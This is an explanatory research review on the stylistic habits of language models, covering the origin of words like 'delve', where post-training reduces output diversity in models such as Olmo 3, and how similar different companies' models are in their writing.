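Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, tested the idea on Meta's Llama models. In March 2024 Scale AI, a company that supplies ratings to AI developers, closed its platform Remotasks to workers in Nigeria. Meta released Llama 2 before the closure, in July 2023, and Llama 3.1 after it, in July 2024. If Nigerian raters helped to tune only Llama 2, tuning should have moved that model, but not Llama 3.1, towards Nigerian English. Meta hasn't said whether it used these workers, but Chooi considers it highly likely that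 Meta used Scale AI.

To look for "delve", Chooi counted pairs of neighbouring words that included it:

| Text | Pairs with "delve" | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 400,782 |
| US English | 22 | 7,004,385 |
| Llama 2, base | 1 | 256,597 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 7 | 223,695 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 2 | 243,634 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 12 | 243,718 |

The rate is about four times as high in the Nigerian texts as in the American ones, and tuning increased it in both models. But the tuned Llama 3.1 has the highest rate of all, although it supposedly had no Nigerian raters. Chooi rightly draws no conclusion from such small counts. They also overstate the number of uses, because one "delve" can belong to two pairs.

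Chooi also compared the frequencies of all word pairs, using a distance that is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with no pairs in common. Tuning increased Llama 2's distance from Nigerian English from 0.691 to 0.695 and its distance from US English from 0.706 to 0.713, so it became more Nigerian only relative to US English. Llama 3.1 also moved further from both, and slightly more from Nigerian English. These differences are tiny, and the two collections contain different kinds of writing.

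The tuned Llama 2 avoided contractions such as "it's", as formal Nigerian English tends to, while Llama 3.1 used more of them. This was the clearest stylistic sign of Nigerian English influence, but a change in Meta's example answers between the two releases would explain the difference equally well.

The experiment with mostly African participants can't settle the matter either, because it had no British or American comparison group. British or American participants might have made the same choices.

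Evidence from other languages doesn't clearly test the dialect hypothesis. Juzek found that models overuse verbs meaning "emphasize" in most of the languages tested, including Finnish and Turkish, and it is hard to see how Nigerian English could directly affect those. But *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out that if models acquire their preferences from mostly English tuning data, the words they overuse in other languages should be translations of the English ones. A habit that began with one group of English speakers could spread this way too. The dialect hypothesis remains possible, but there is no good evidence for it.

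### Are formal settings responsible instead?

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that tuning doesn't cause these preferences. Mahapatra had 13 models write 1,000 texts each in response to 15 prompts, such as a request for a detailed analysis of remote work. The study then compared how often 24 features, from "delve into" to bullet points and semicolons, appeared in these texts and in large collections of mostly human text. A ratio of 1 means that a feature is equally common in a model's output and in those collections. For the four models available in both base and tuned versions, the average ratios were as follows.

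| Model | Base | Tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that tuning doesn't add to the distinctive style, attributing it instead to the settings in which people use chatbots. A pretraining corpus contains stories, forum posts and much else, but users mostly ask for explanations, which have more headings, lists and formal phrases. These features then reinforce themselves, since the most likely thing to follow one bullet point is another.

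These tests do not rule out an effect of tuning. The ratio rose in three of the four models, and the average change was +373%. The p-value of 0.26 means only that a difference this large could be noise, and the averages are extremely noisy. Headings were about 2,100 times as common in the tuned OLMo as in the baseline, where they hardly occur, and this one feature accounts for more than four fifths of OLMo's average of 104.6.

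A formal setting can't explain why Llama's tuned version used "underscore" 29 times as often as its base version when both were continuing the same scientific abstracts. Nor can it explain why GPT-3.5 used "delves" in abstracts nearly 600 times as often as human authors did, since human-written abstracts are also formal. Formal settings probably explain some of the headings and lists.

Mahapatra's best evidence is that the highest rate of "delve into" came from a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, at about 178 times the baseline. But the phrase occurs only about 18 times in the baseline's 30 million tokens, and the baseline is a substitute for Llama's training data, which Meta hasn't released. A recent base model may also have learned "delve into" from the output of earlier tuned models in its pretraining data. That would shrink the gap between base and tuned versions even if tuning were the original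 cause.

Mahapatra's choice of prompts may also hide part of the effect, because all 15 ask for informative writing, where tuning seems to change overall style least. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) compared how closely models match human style across many genres. Base models generally came closer than tuned ones, and the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall. The tuned version of GPT-3.5 wrote in roughly the same style as a base version in informative genres, but its fiction was further from human writing.

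Tuning can remove habits as well as create them. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B wrote essays on ten topics. The base model used four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the tuned model used none in about 9,200. Four dashes are a small sample, but Mahapatra also found that most models use em dashes less than the baseline, with GPT-4o-mini the main exception. Em dashes, one of the best-known signs of chatbot prose, are therefore a habit of particular models and not a general result of tuning.

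The same seems true of a Mandarin construction resembling "not X, but Y", which Chinese readers associate with AI. *Not X, but When* (2026) measured it in 12 open models from five families, both base models and versions after SFT and DPO. These models used it 0 to 1.4 times per 10,000 characters, and ten of the 12 used it less than human writers, whose rate was 0.9. Commercial models offered through paid interfaces used it 2.4 to 8.7 times. Standard SFT and DPO evidently don't always produce this habit. It may come from the commercial models' own preference data or later stages of training, though these models may also be larger than the open ones, which have only about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

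## At which stage of training do outputs become less varied?

In open models whose developers have released a copy from every stage of training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, often removes more variety than preference tuning does. Preference tuning is usually blamed because, in theory, it concentrates a model on a few high-scoring answers. The loss of variety needs a separate explanation from the overuse of particular words, since a model can overuse "underscore" and still give a different answer every time.

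### Measuring variety

Suppose two chatbots each answer the question "What should I do on Sunday afternoon?" four times.

| Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|
| Go for a walk. | Go for a walk. |
| Take a stroll. | Go for a swim. |
| Stretch your legs outdoors. | Go for a meal. |
| Head out on foot. | Go for a drive. |

A keeps changing its wording but always suggests walking, while B makes four different suggestions in nearly the same words. The simplest measure of variety is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. This ratio is 14 out of 15 for A and 7 out of 16 for B, so A seems far more varied. Researchers also count sequences of up to five words and correct for length, because longer texts repeat more.

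Embeddings, which represent similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, give the opposite ranking. *Semantic diversity* is the average distance between pairs of answers:

$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers and $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$. The cosine is 1 for two answers with the same embedding and about 0 for two unrelated ones. Ideally, A would score 0 and B close to 1. Real scores are less extreme, partly because B's suggestions are all leisure activities.

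The Vendi score turns these similarities into an effective number of different answers. If the answers fall into groups with the same meaning, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the score is

$$V=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

Four unrelated suggestions score 4 and four paraphrases score 1. Three suggestions to walk and one to swim score about 1.8. (When answers are only partly similar, the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by $K$.)

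*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports how well such measures match human-made examples. Crowd workers had written five different continuations of a text, then five paraphrases of one of them. In one collection, embeddings distinguished the two kinds of set 79% to 90% of the time, and distinct word sequences 68% to 77%. In another, where the wording was equally varied in both kinds, the figures were 76% to 85% for embeddings and 51% for word sequences, which is about chance.

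### The early evidence against RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from an SFT version and 16 from a version also trained with RLHF. GPT-4 rated the RLHF summaries higher, but summaries of the same post were much less varied in both word sequences and embeddings. Across summaries of different posts, the two versions differed much less in variety.

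The result from Kirk and colleagues became well-known evidence that RLHF reduces variety more than SFT does, but it shows only that RLHF reduces variety further after SFT. They didn't measure the base model's diversity, so their results can't show how much SFT had already removed. On general instruction following, which is closer to what chatbots do, they found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF models, though they suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers.

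In one experiment, increasing the penalty for moving away from the SFT model made outputs less varied. This contradicts the simple theory of preference tuning, in which a heavier penalty should preserve variety. The paper doesn't explain the result.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure each stage separately. It found that SFT and reward-based tuning had different effects on two kinds of variety: the spread of a model's next-token probabilities and the differences between its finished answers.

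### Three routes from one base model

The most detailed comparison comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the others come from three lines of post-training:

- The Think line learns to reason at length before answering. In SFT, it imitated about 2.3 million answers from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
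- The Instruct line answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- The RL-Zero line has six models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks.

The researchers gave all 13 models 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions on contested topics. Each model answered every prompt 16 times. For the Think models, they removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

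| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Karouzos and colleagues used a lower temperature than the base model's developers recommend. Lower temperatures make answers less random, and this one reduced the base model's diversity by 11%. The sampling settings therefore don't explain the drop, which would have been slightly larger at the recommended temperature.

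### Why imitation can narrow a model

Preference tuning can't be the only cause, because the Think line lost most of its variety before preference tuning began. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this loss to imitating only two teacher models, whose answers were probably similar.

SFT can also restore variety, as it did in the Instruct line. Training for that line started from the Think model after SFT, when it had 38% of the base model's diversity. Further SFT on the broader set of examples raised this to 62%. The 38-point loss in the table is therefore the net result of a larger loss and a partial recovery, both from SFT.

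Skobelev and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no built-in tendency to reduce variety. With enough examples, the variety of a model's output moves towards that of the answers it imitates, whether that means an increase or a decrease. With few examples, the output can end up more or less varied than those answers. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that SFT narrowed the output of models from several families. They propose that this happens because the models neglect rare patterns in the examples and forget some of what they learned in pretraining.

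However, the Think and Instruct examples differ in topics and format as well as in the number of teachers. To show that more teachers preserve variety, an experiment would have to change only the number of teachers.

Preference tuning still reduces variety. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, more than a third, compared with about a tenth of what remained in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model's answers were already so similar that DPO could make them only slightly more alike.

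The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct line, most of the loss on news summaries came at DPO. But on the tasks closest to everyday chatbot use, most of it came at SFT:

| Task | Loss at SFT | Loss at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 65 | 11 |
| Requests from real users (WildBench) | 61 | 2 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 49 | 9 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 47 | 15 |
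| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 20 | 53 |

A small experiment shows that several training methods can narrow a model if all its training examples lean the same way. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions about cultural values, always rewarding one side, such as individual choice over the needs of the group. The favoured side came to dominate with SFT, RLHF and DPO, including on topics left out of training. With further training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when asked to.

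The RL-Zero models may have stayed varied, at 93%, partly because training changed them so little. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think, and their stories were about as good as the base model's. Their result also doesn't show that RLHF leaves variety intact, because most of these models were trained on checkable tasks rather than to please human raters.

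Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning first made the Think models' answers more alike. They turned the reasoning off and concluded that variety didn't recover on any task. Their figures support this for most tasks but not for summaries. When the finished model summarized Reddit posts without reasoning, its semantic diversity doubled, from 0.16 to 0.32. The summaries also became worse, so some of the added variety was probably error.

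### Varied words, similar meanings

In the finished Olmo models, variety of wording often increased while variety of meaning fell. In story writing, the clearest case, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Variety of wording rose on ten of the 15 tasks and fell on five, including both programming tasks. The Instruct model shows the same split.

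Some of the increase may not reflect real differences between answers, because the word-sequence score also drops when a model repeats itself within one answer, as base models often do at low temperatures. Consistent with this, the base model's story score was higher (0.36) at the recommended temperature.

In other experiments, tuning made both wording and meaning less varied. Kirk and colleagues found this in summaries of Reddit posts. Khoriaty and colleagues also found it after cutting the answers to each prompt to equal length.

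Still, the Olmo results are a reason not to use marker words to measure variety. New models could stop using "delve" without their ideas becoming more varied.

### How much of the loss is just fewer mistakes?

Some loss of variety is welcome. If a base model gets a sum right in eight of 16 attempts and makes eight different mistakes, a tuned model that is right all 16 times is less varied only because it has stopped making those mistakes.

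Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring diversity again among the correct answers only. Any loss that remains is real narrowing, because it can't come from removing mistakes. By their estimate, real narrowing made up:

- 83% of the loss on instructions with a checkable requirement, such as a word limit
- 57% to 64% on mathematics
- 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems
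- less than 10% on HumanEval, another programming test

The estimates for programming are rough. The published average scores imply that more than 60% of the loss on MBPP was real narrowing. The base model also solved few HumanEval problems, so there were few correct programs to compare. Still, a measure of program structure suggests that the two tests differ. Between the base model and the finished Think model, the average structural distance among correct programs fell from 0.93 to 0.59 on MBPP, but only from 0.59 to 0.53 on HumanEval.

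Stories and opinions have no correct answers, so the same test isn't possible. GPT-4.1 mini picked the finished models' stories over the base model's 97% of the time, even though the effective number of different stories per prompt had fallen from 6.9 to 2.6. This change helps a reader who wants one good story, but if a thousand people give a chatbot the same prompt, the stories they get will probably be more alike.

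On contested topics, the effective number of answers fell from 4.6 to 1.6 in both lines. This could mean that models now express fewer viewpoints, but distances between embeddings don't show which views have gone. A separate program checked whether answers implied or contradicted one another. On balance, the Think model's answers still contradicted one another slightly, while the Instruct model's leaned slightly towards agreement. The researchers can't tell whether the Think model's contradictions reflect a range of views or incoherence.

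### Do other models narrow at the same stages?

The Olmo 3 results all come from one family of fairly small models, and other families have different training data. The studies of other models all find that SFT makes output less varied, but they differ on how much of the total loss of variety it causes.

Khoriaty and colleagues tested the older OLMo 2, also with 7 billion parameters. They gave a separate base model ten answers to the same prompt, one after another, and measured how hard the last was to predict from the earlier ones, giving less weight to implausible text. On general prompts, the score fell from 0.48 for the OLMo 2 base model to 0.33 after SFT, 0.29 after DPO and 0.28 after reinforcement learning. About three quarters of the drop therefore came at the SFT stage. But the tuned models received each prompt in a chat format, while the OLMo 2 base model received only the prompt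 itself, so some of the first drop may come from the format.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used a narrower test. They asked models to pick between options with given probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and measured how far 200 picks were from that target (0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap). For OLMo 2, the average distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning, so SFT and DPO increased it by about the same amount.

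The distance was also larger in the tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 than in their base versions. Mistral's rose from 0.20 to 0.45, although public descriptions of its training mention SFT but not RLHF. A version of Qwen with extra pretraining on code, and no training to follow instructions, did no worse than its base model. This suggests the cause is training a model to be an assistant, not just training it for longer.

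These comparisons all involve models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Large commercial chatbots can be repetitive too. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of attempts. But without access to GPT-4o's base model and intermediate versions, outside researchers can't tell which training stage caused the repetition.

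## Do models from different companies write alike?

Models from different companies often give similar answers to the same open-ended prompt, but researchers disagree about how similar the answers are. Using different chatbots would help keep people's writing varied if each chatbot had its own narrow set of ideas, but it helps little if they all favour the same ones.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

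Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 English prompts from real chatbot users, each with many possible good answers. They had 25 models answer 100 of these prompts 50 times each, at settings that allow plenty of randomness. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The researchers measured how similar the answers were by comparing their embeddings, the same kind of measure that showed the loss of variety in Olmo 3. When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3's answers had an average similarity of 0.82 to those of one Qwen model and 0.81 to GPT-4o's. Answers to unrelated prompts had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2.

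Some answers also shared whole phrases. Asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth, but because they come from the same company, this is little evidence that models from different companies write alike.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers to each prompt and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight different models. If every model wrote in its own way, they would all have come from a single model.

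In the best-known result, the researchers made a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings of answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". The answers seemed to form two clusters, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

### How similar are answers with different ideas?

Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually have a similar tone and length, so their embeddings will be fairly similar even if their ideas differ. A comparison with unrelated prompts can't show how much of the similarity comes from these shared features. Jiang and colleagues call the comparison a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

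Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models. For each of 15 prompts, they took 100 answers and had a language model label the main idea of each one. They then compared pairs of answers with different main ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70, and 20% of the pairs scored above 0.8.

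The researchers also grouped the answers to 50 prompts automatically by their embeddings. Pairs of answers from different groups had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% scored above 0.8. Nobody checked what the groups had in common, so some of these pairs may still have expressed the same idea.

Two models could therefore average 0.71 without ever producing the same idea, but an average of 0.82 is harder to explain this way.

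Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a smaller effect remains. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs of answers scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among answers with different ideas. But that test compared answers from the same model, at unusual sampling settings, so the remaining effect is evidence that models repeat themselves. It doesn't measure how often models from different companies repeat one another.

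The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret. If the 50 answers were drawn at random from the pool, each model would have about a 13% chance of being absent ($0.96^{50}$), so about 22 of the 25 would appear. Eight is between complete separation and complete mixing, but nobody has measured what the figure would be for 25 people with their own writing styles.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time prompt with 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a language model list what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some answers used several metaphors, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. In the answers from the 43 original models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. Both collections therefore have one dominant metaphor and many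 rare ones, rather than two clusters.

This corrects the description but doesn't make the models look more varied. If a river appears in 80.5% of answers, two answers picked at random will both mention one about 65% of the time. But time was the second most concentrated of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, which also included love, travel and the Internet. On average, the most common idea for a topic accounted for 39% of the answers.

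People might also choose the river, a comparison that goes back at least to Heraclitus. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers, so their results can't show whether models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues asked crowd workers to answer three prompts, but didn't use the answers because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

### Are people's answers more varied?

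*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with human ones. It uses 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Most of the prompts had about three answers by different people, and 23 open models from five families answered each prompt 50 times.

The average similarity was 0.657 between two people, 0.750 between two different models and 0.857 between two answers from the same model. Switching models therefore closes only about half of the gap in variety between one model and a group of people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the people were. The other eight all included a very small model whose text in languages other than English often broke down.

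Models were more alike than people in every language except Basque. Basque is one of the languages these models translate into worst, so clumsy or broken text may have made their answers look more varied than they were.

This study fills part of the gap that Schaeffer and colleagues identified by comparing different models with different people on the same prompts. But the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones (an average of 2,337 characters, against 585). Longer answers have room for more of the obvious points, which could make them more alike. Davey and colleagues checked for this by cutting answers to 500 characters, but only when comparing answers from the same model. They also used only one embedding program to compare different models.

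A gap of 0.093 in embedding similarity can't be converted into a number of shared ideas either. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate 90 pairs of model answers for similarity in meaning. These ratings correlated with embedding similarity at only 0.42. Embedding similarity was almost unrelated to whether two answers were of similar length or both used lists, so a shared layout probably isn't the main reason for the gap between models and people.

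Creativity tests give similar results. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after they allowed for differences in how the answers were structured. It is fairly safe to conclude that models are more alike than people on such tasks. The size of the difference is less certain, as is whether it holds for the largest commercial chatbots on everyday prompts.

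### Elias and the lighthouse

The similarity can also be seen in stories, without using embeddings. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five slightly different prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story". Each model answered each prompt 1,000 times, giving 20,000 stories.

Hamilton and Mimno found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words: the names "Elias", "Mara" and "Elara", the place "lighthouse", and the occupations "keeper", "clockmaker", "baker", "fisherman", "librarian", "mayor" and "conductor". "Lighthouse" alone appeared in 51.2% of the stories and "Elias" in 26.5%. The researchers chose these words because they were so common in these same stories, so the 88.3% figure might be lower in a new collection.

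The total also hides large differences between the models. The table gives uses per million words.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | Olmo 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 1 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |

All four models write about lighthouses far more often than human authors do, but each of the three names appears mainly in one model's stories. Claude hardly uses any of the names, but it titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

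Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source of these words by comparing the models' stories with 2,700 English-language novels from 2007 to 2021 and with Olmo 3's public training data. The figures are again uses per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Novels | Web fiction in pretraining | Stories in post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
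| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |

Novels are an imperfect comparison, because novelists don't work from a bare instruction to write a story, as the models did. But this difference could hardly explain why "Elias" is 900 times as common in the models' stories as in the novels.

The names are more common in the post-training data than in novels or web fiction, but they are still rare. Of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Most of the stories without these words were quite different, and many were fan fiction or adult content.

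Preference tuning can turn a slight preference into a strong habit, so a few hundred lighthouse stories in the preference data could have a large effect. But the higher rate in the DPO data is weak evidence of this, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair. If "Elias" was just as common in the rejected stories, those pairs did not train Olmo to favour the name. Hamilton and Mimno also did not generate stories with earlier versions of Olmo 3, which would have shown when lighthouses began to appear in its stories.

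They suggest that training against copyrighted characters and adult content leaves models with a small stock of harmless stories. This would explain why the result differs so much from most of the post-training stories, but nobody has tested this explanation.

### Where could the similarity come from?

Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the similarity open. Similar pretraining text is the explanation researchers have tested most directly. Developers train on much of the same web text, so their base models may already favour the same ideas.

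Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked three base models for metaphors on five topics. The answers varied when the opening was plain ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is"). They became much more alike when the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before it, as if an assistant were speaking. The table shows each model's most common comparison with this longer opening, and how often it appeared.

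| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Base models from three developers therefore tend to give some of the same answers before any post-training. However, recent pretraining corpora contain chatbot conversations, so a base model prompted with "Sure! Happy to help." may be imitating chatbots in its training data. The similarity would then come from other models' post-training. Prompts with three well-known metaphors, such as "Life is a journey", and no assistant phrase also made the answers more alike, but such prompts are likely to prompt another cliché. Repeating the test on base models from before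 ChatGPT would help to show whether the similarity comes from chatbot text or arises without it.

Fortier and colleagues also tested the effect of SFT. They trained the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which used the five topics or their usual comparisons. The model still had a clear favourite metaphor for most topics. Adding one example of that favourite raised its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding one example of an odd food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect.

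The researchers conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify a preference but can't introduce one. Their results contradict the strong version of this claim, because the model learned the odd metaphor for time after five to seven copies. Real SFT sets can contain millions of examples, so a few repetitions of an idea wouldn't be unusual.

Developers may also use the same preference data. Hamilton and Mimno think this is likely because several large collections are public. In one of them, UltraFeedback, 13.8% of the 341 stories in Olmo's data contained one of the 11 words. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their preference data, so outsiders can't check whether these companies used the same collections.

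Qiu and colleagues provide indirect evidence by comparing Olmo 3 with Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on different base models. The average embedding distance between the two fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning, so preference tuning made the outputs of two separately pretrained models more similar in meaning. Similar preference data would have this effect, but the same institute tuned both models, and the study didn't compare them with models tuned on unrelated data.

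Companies that use separate data could still end up with similar models if their raters are similar. Zhang and colleagues found a liking for familiar text in several preference datasets, which would push every developer's model towards typical answers. This would explain why different models describe time as a river better than it would explain why they choose a name as rare as "Elara". No study has tested whether companies with different raters end up with models that differ more.

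Developers also use reward models and other automatic judges, which could share preferences. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, then compared the average ratings with automatic scores. The two agreed less among answers that people considered similar in quality. The researchers argue that automatic judges score some answers above others that people value equally, which would push models towards the higher-scoring ones. However, correlations usually fall when the ratings cover a narrower range, so this is weak evidence. The researchers also didn't test whether different judges favour the same answers, which would have to be true for judges to make models alike.

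Finally, models may learn habits from one another. Some of this copying is deliberate, as when Olmo 3 was trained on answers from other companies' models. The name "Elara" seems to have spread this way. It is almost absent from the novels and rare in web fiction, but it appears 108 times per million words in Olmo's post-training stories, so other models probably wrote many of the stories that contain it. Copying can explain how a habit spreads between companies but not how it began. To measure the effect of copying, researchers would have to train the same base model on answers from different teacher models and see whether it picks up each one's habits.

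These explanations can all be partly right. Pretraining may supply a set of likely ideas, and post-training may then narrow that set in similar ways at different companies. The base-model results support this account for common metaphors, but nobody has checked whether base models also favour the lighthouse stories.

### What still sets models apart?

Models differ more in wording and presentation than in meaning. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts, using 25 measures. Average embedding similarity was 0.90 between two answers from the same model and 0.82 between answers from different models. The corresponding BLEU scores, which measure shared word sequences, were 0.16 and 0.06. Long shared phrases like the one about iPhones are therefore not typical.

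Headings and stock phrases distinguish models more clearly. About 8% of answer pairs from the same model differed in whether they used headings, compared with 40% of pairs from different models. For stock openings, the figures were 7% and 32%.

Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026, taking one release from each family per year. By 2026, each model's answers had become more alike on most measures, but the families had moved apart in several ways. Differences in how they ended their answers grew by 169%, though differences in their use of lists shrank by 40%. The embedding distance between families, a measure of difference in meaning, fell by 10%, but when the researchers matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance grew by 9.6%. The models also changed in size and design over these years, so the trends don't show that any particular training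 method was responsible.

Character names are another good way to tell models apart. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied stories by 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. With ordinary prompts, models gave their favourite name to more than a fifth of their named characters on average. Favourite names can differ within a company and be shared across companies. Gemini Flash Lite preferred "Elias" in all four languages, while Gemma 3, also from Google, preferred "Tiber" in English. A model from the French company Mistral also favoured "Elias".

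"Elara", "Elias" and "Leo" were among the five most common names in every language, but the lists of the 50 most common names in any two languages overlapped by only 9% on average. The names' frequencies also didn't simply match their popularity among real babies. The models named 16.6% of the characters in the French stories "Leo", but only 0.7% of babies in the French register had that name.

Overall style doesn't group models by company either. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* had 16 models continue human texts in English and Czech, and measured style by the frequencies of many grammatical features. It found no single AI language, though most models moved away from the human texts in similar directions. For example, their English texts were less conversational and relied less on the reader knowing the situation. But when the researchers grouped models by these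 changes, those from the same company usually landed in different groups. Instructions also affected style. With ChatGPT's long default instructions, GPT-3.5 was closer in style to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o than to GPT-3.5 with a short prompt.

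## How does model-written text get into training data?

Language models can influence a new model's training in four ways. Web crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, gather model-written text along with human writing. Developers use models to generate text for pretraining. They also reuse models' answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Models often replace human raters in preference tuning, so their judgements can shape a new model even if it isn't trained on any of their text.

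Only the crawler route depends on people publishing chatbot prose, since the other three can run entirely inside one company. The largest developers confirm that they train on text their own models wrote. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining, and pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected until about May 2026. It also lists synthetic (model-produced) data from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) describes a similar mix for Claude Opus 5, with some of the synthetic data coming from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists synthetic data from Gemini 3 models for the Gemini 3 Pro family.

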